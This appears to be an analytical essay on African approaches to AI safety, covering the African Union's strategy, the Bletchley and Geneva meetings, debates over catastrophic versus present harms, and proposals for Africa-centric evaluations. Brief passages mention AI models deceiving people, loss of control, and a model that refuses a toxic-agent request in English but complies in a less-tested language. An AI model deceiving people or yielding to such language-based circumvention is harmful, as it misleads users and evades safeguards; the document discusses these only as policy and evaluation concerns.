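Governments have argued about AI safety at a series of international meetings since 2023, and they have used the term for at least three concerns. The first is cybersecurity, which means keeping intruders out of AI systems and stopping criminals from using AI to attack other systems. A minister who promises "safe AI" may mean only this. The second is social harm, which includes disinformation, discrimination, unlawful surveillance and job losses. The third is catastrophic harm, which means death or economic damage on a huge scale, either because someone uses AI as a weapon or because people lose control of a system that pursues goals they didn't intend.

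### Safety in the Continental Strategy

The African Union begins its section on safety with cybersecurity. It considers AI systems safe if unauthorised people can't get into them and operators find and contain any breach quickly. It then discusses fake news, hate speech, online violence against women and illegal surveillance.

The list of threats from generative AI in the African Union's strategy comes from a British government paper, which covers digital risks such as fraud, risks to political systems, and physical risks as AI enters infrastructure and weapons. Britain published the paper in October 2023 as an annex to a discussion paper for the first AI Safety Summit. The annex's forecasts ran only to 2025, the year the African Union planned to start carrying out its strategy. The discussion paper also discussed loss of control, but the African Union didn't use that part.

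A passage on military AI comes closer to describing a catastrophe. An AI system might wrongly predict an attack, leading one army to mobilise and its rival to respond, and each move would seem to confirm the forecast. Many people could die this way because commanders trusted a bad forecast, not because a machine had escaped their control.

The only phrase that could cover loss of control comes four pages later, in a section on diplomacy, where the African Union asks its Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It doesn't explain the phrase, and the tasks listed under it, such as training diplomats and bidding to host events, don't deal with such risks specifically. Earlier African Union texts were bolder. Turobov quotes one that describes AI as "the last invention of humanity", an idea usually associated with machines that outdo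 people at everything, including inventing. Within a few years, he finds, the organisation was writing mostly about crop diseases, schools and start-ups.

| Meaning of safety | What the strategy covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Intrusion, data breaches, attacks on infrastructure | Better national cybersecurity strategies |
| Social harm | Disinformation, hate speech, surveillance, abuse of women and children | A centre to analyse risks; stronger child protection law |
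| Catastrophic harm or loss of control | Military escalation; "existential risks", unexplained | An expert group on peace and security; a part in global debates |

Neither the safety section nor the line on existential risks mentions ubuntu.

### The centre, the conference and the experts

The African Union planned to designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, hold an annual conference on the subject, and set up an expert group on AI, peace and security. It scheduled the selection of centres of excellence for 2025 and 2026, so it has until the end of December 2026 to choose them.

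*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that the African Union has appointed an expert group to advise on AI and its effects on peace, security and governance. The Union's Peace and Security Council adopted a communiqué on AI at a ministerial meeting in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

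The AI safety centre and conference do not appear to have been established. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere in Africa. They proposed a continental one, along with an annual forum with a mandate of at least ten years. Almost a year later, Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, was still calling for a regional institute under the African Union. The closest event to the conference was a 2025 policy dialogue in Addis Ababa on developing and regulating AI. PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration* reports participants from more than 40 African countries, but as the title suggests, safety was not the main subject.

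This difference exists because the African Union already had a council and regular meetings on peace and security and could add AI to the agenda, whereas a safety centre needs engineers and computing power, which are scarce.

Others have started or proposed smaller bodies. The University of Cape Town hosts an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, and South Africa's withdrawn draft policy proposed a national institute. On 27 October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority and a partner called AICE Africa launched a centre in Mbabane. The centre plans to train people and build a laboratory to test AI systems against local conditions, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The work described is mostly about standards, reliability and data protection rather than loss of control over AI.

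### From Bletchley to Geneva

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 28 that signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. Three African governments had therefore accepted catastrophic risk as a subject for diplomacy eight months before the African Union put existential risks into its strategy. The declaration, which doesn't mention ubuntu, also welcomed help for developing countries building their own AI capacity.

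A year later, Kenya joined the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes, represented by its technology envoy, Philip Thigo. Kenya is still the only African member, and it joined without an institute of its own, so it can take part in discussions about how to test advanced models but can't do much of the testing. Orembo, who serves on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, welcomes a scheme in which the communications regulator supervises trials of new AI applications, but says Kenya still needs the skills to evaluate imported systems independently.

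African governments gave less attention to safety when they wrote the text themselves. Segun and colleagues found little about safety in the April 2025 Kigali summit declaration, which is best known for a planned $60 billion fund for African AI.

Ubuntu appears most prominently in the declaration that G20 leaders adopted in Johannesburg in November 2025, under South Africa's presidency. Near the beginning, the leaders use it to explain why nations can't thrive in isolation. Much later, they support safe and trustworthy AI and welcome the AI for Africa initiative, but cooperation under the initiative is voluntary, and they don't derive the initiative from ubuntu. Ubuntu serves as framing here, since every commitment on AI would be the same without the word.

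By 2026 the word "safety" was no longer in the title of the global AI summits. Britain had hosted an AI Safety Summit, but the one India hosted that February was called the AI Impact Summit. On 20 February, during the same week, a roundtable on safe AI for Africa discussed dependence on foreign suppliers. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* reports several practical ideas, including safety benchmarks in government purchasing, more than one supplier for critical infrastructure, and government-maintained alternatives that don't use AI. The last idea is a good one even without an appeal to ubuntu, because a hospital with paper records can keep working when its AI supplier goes offline.

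The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026. allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026) describes two days of talks among governments, companies, academics and civil society. According to Orembo, the session on safety was mostly about making national rules compatible, so delegates spent little time on what safety is. Scientists warned that advanced models had proved capable of deceiving people. A South African delegate demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries.

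That demand is about equity and representation. A delegate from Pakistan made a similar point in Geneva, objecting that a few countries and companies write the safety standards, and Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrated infrastructure leads to concentrated evidence about risk. Unlike Pakistan and Costa Rica, South Africa could have drawn on its judges' long experience with ubuntu, but Orembo does not report that it did.

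The UN's new scientific panel on AI also presented a preliminary report at the dialogue, which supports part of the African case. The panel found that the risks fall disproportionately on poorer countries, and that AI systems are least predictable where resources are scarcest. Its examples include a translation system that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harms?

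Some critics think work on catastrophic risk comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms. *Whose Safety?* (2026) puts this most strongly, although its subject is anti-Black racism in general rather than Africa. It reports a "complete absence" in the AI safety literature of attempts to address racial harm, and concludes that AI safety isn't intended to save everyone. Its analysis relies on the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of man as if he were all of humanity.

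A gap in the literature is evidence of neglect, though part of it may exist because researchers who study racial bias often call their field AI ethics or fairness rather than AI safety. The gap doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely, or that people who study bioweapons would otherwise have studied racism.

Orembo makes a more moderate case. She accepts that deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons deserve serious attention, but distinguishes these "model risks" from "deployment risks", which depend on who uses a system and where. Her examples include a credit score that shuts out informal workers and a welfare system with no appeal. A model that passes every test for dangerous capabilities could still cause both. Similarly, the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) asks whose water a data centre will use for cooling.

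Orembo also calls deployment risks "existential" because of their slow violence. I think the word weakens her case for testing systems where people use them, which is good enough without it. A welfare system without appeals can ruin a family, but a later government can add appeals, while nobody can reverse an extinction.

African governments rarely mention catastrophic risk from AI. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) reviewed 35 speeches and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union. The risks discussed in these texts were nearly always disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found very little on what they call structural risks, which include extreme concentrations of power and AI systems with harmful goals. The complaint that catastrophic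 risk distracts from other concerns therefore applies much more to foreign laboratories and summits than to African governments.

Their conclusion that structural risks seem to get no attention "at all" is slightly too strong. They themselves note that Kenya's strategy discusses the power of large platforms and that the African Union's strategy has a line on existential risks.

### Exposed to both

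Many African safety researchers reject the choice between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophic ones. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) expect advanced AI to do disproportionate damage on the continent. They want Africa to develop its own experts and take a larger part in international governance, and they suggest that the Africa AI Council start with a temporary working group.

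The most detailed argument comes from Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*. Several of them work at the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, or at the University of Cape Town's hub. They start from how companies define a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, set the economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but roughly 150% of Kenya's, so an AI failure could bankrupt Kenya and still fall below the threshold.

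Ireri and colleagues would instead count a loss of 5% of a country's GDP, or the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Five percent of GDP is about $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy. They adjust the financial loss to the size of the economy but don't adjust the number of people killed or gravely injured to the size of the country, which seems right.

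The harm must also be sudden, and it must be something that wouldn't have happened without the AI system. The suddenness condition excludes most of Orembo's examples, which involve slow damage. African researchers who agree that the continent needs its own tests may therefore disagree about what to test for.

A wrong recommendation from a medical AI tool is more dangerous where the nurse has no time to check it and the nearest hospital has no power. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. According to Ireri and colleagues, only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage.

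They looked separately at misalignment, in which a model fails to follow human intentions, and found nothing specifically African about it. Engineers everywhere use the same training methods and similar model designs. African data differ from Western data but still record human behaviour, so they can expose a hidden fault without creating a new type of fault. For example, someone in Kano might be the first to find that a model that refuses in English to explain how to make a toxic agent complies in a language its developers hardly tested, but the weakness would be universal.

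Testing for such faults costs money. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project generating 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce, could cost $6,000 a month. At their quoted price of $10 per million tokens, it would cost $500, so they may have given the bill for a year. They estimate that the equipment to run the largest open models independently costs from $40,000 to more than $300,000, even second-hand. They suggest using small models for routine checks and sharing machines between institutions.

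### Development first

Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker and investor, said in 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while ordinary electricity isn't available. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI" (both quoted in Iluobe and Selvan). Elumelu would have Africa fix the power supply first, while Abiy fears adopting AI too slowly, and neither view gives safety much priority.

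Abiy's priority is closer to official policy. Iluobe and Selvan read 14 strategies and frameworks and rated all of them high on development. They rated only Nigeria's and Morocco's high on safety, and six others low. The ratings depend on the researchers' judgment and on which documents they used. Ethiopia's strategy, for instance, scored medium to high on safety, but statements by the country's leaders scored low.

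Iluobe and Selvan dispute one defence of this ranking, which is that safety is a luxury a government can reasonably postpone until people have clinics and schools. They argue that disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm, and that technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent. They also warn that early choices of infrastructure and suppliers are hard to reverse.

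Their reply works well for systems that a government buys. If a health ministry can afford an AI tool for its clinics, it can afford to check whether the tool understands the patients, and a tool that doesn't is a poor investment in development. The reply is weaker on loss of control, because Lesotho can't change how a company in California trains its models, and one more official at a summit may do less good than one more nurse. Sharing the cost through the African Union would weaken that objection, which is the best reason for the centre the Union planned.

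African governments have also demanded strict rules where the danger is familiar. Turobov reports that the African Union has called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, a firmer position than many other governments have taken. The Union cited the routine use of such weapons by warring parties in Libya, and al-Shabaab's use of drones to watch African Union troops. The demand comes from experience of war, and Turobov doesn't connect it with an African ethical value.

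### Would relational ethics change safety work?

Segun and colleagues base their agenda on human rights. Segun had written about African ethical values and AI only a year earlier, so he knew of the alternative. The rights-based approach already includes community participation in developing AI, which is also the most common practical suggestion in writing on ubuntu. Their other proposals include a system to detect deepfakes and disinformation early, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages. They give accuracy and inclusion as their reasons.

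Orembo writes that risk is "relational", meaning that harm arises from the way an AI system, an institution and a society interact. This is a claim about what causes harm, not about anyone's duties. Ireri and colleagues take a similar idea from existing research on AI evaluation, where the "portability trap" means assuming that a tool that works in one society will be safe in another.

Their recommendations to foreign developers come closest to creating new duties. Frontier companies would adopt an economic threshold that varies with the size of a country, and would test models under conditions common in poorer countries. An outsider could check a company's published safety framework for such a threshold, and none of the three main international texts requires one. But the threshold is justified on the grounds that small economies recover less easily, so it would not be a distinct duty based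 on African ethics.

A relational ethic could still affect what evaluators test. Ireri and colleagues define misalignment as a failure to follow human intent, which leaves open whose intent counts. Suppose an AI system manages a farmer's irrigation pump exactly as she wants and leaves her neighbours downstream without water. The system would pass a test that checks only whether it obeyed her. A follower of ubuntu would want the test to cover the effect on the neighbours too, which developers could add without much difficulty. Metz's objection to machines that maximise utility also concerns what designers should aim for, and helps less with keeping control of the systems they build.

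Incitement is probably the best subject for a duty based on ubuntu. Ireri and colleagues suggest testing whether a model will write material designed to inflame local ethnic or political divisions. UNESCO's ubuntu-inspired passage on AI that divides people lacks a measure, and this test would supply one. A government could require any company that offers a chatbot in Amharic or Oromo to run the test before release and publish the results, and could cite the UNESCO passage and ubuntu as its reasons. The EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models, but it covers only systemic risks that significantly affect the European market. A company could follow all three international texts and never run the test in Oromo, so the rule would be a distinct requirement. Independent testers would have to decide what counts as incitement, because a government at war might call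 its critics' speech incitement.

Ubuntu could also support a broader objection to catastrophic risk. A company that takes even a small chance of losing control of its systems imposes that chance on people in Malawi who have had no say. On Metz's account of harmony, failing to involve them would be part of the wrong, however small the risk. Democratic principles could support the same objection, and nobody has worked out how a company would consult the whole world. In Geneva, the delegates Orembo quotes asked for something more limited, a say in writing the standards.

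African and European organisations started a four-year project in June 2026 to bring African perspectives into global AI rules, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project*. The project could begin by drafting an incitement test for one language, which Kenya could then propose to the network of AI safety institutes.
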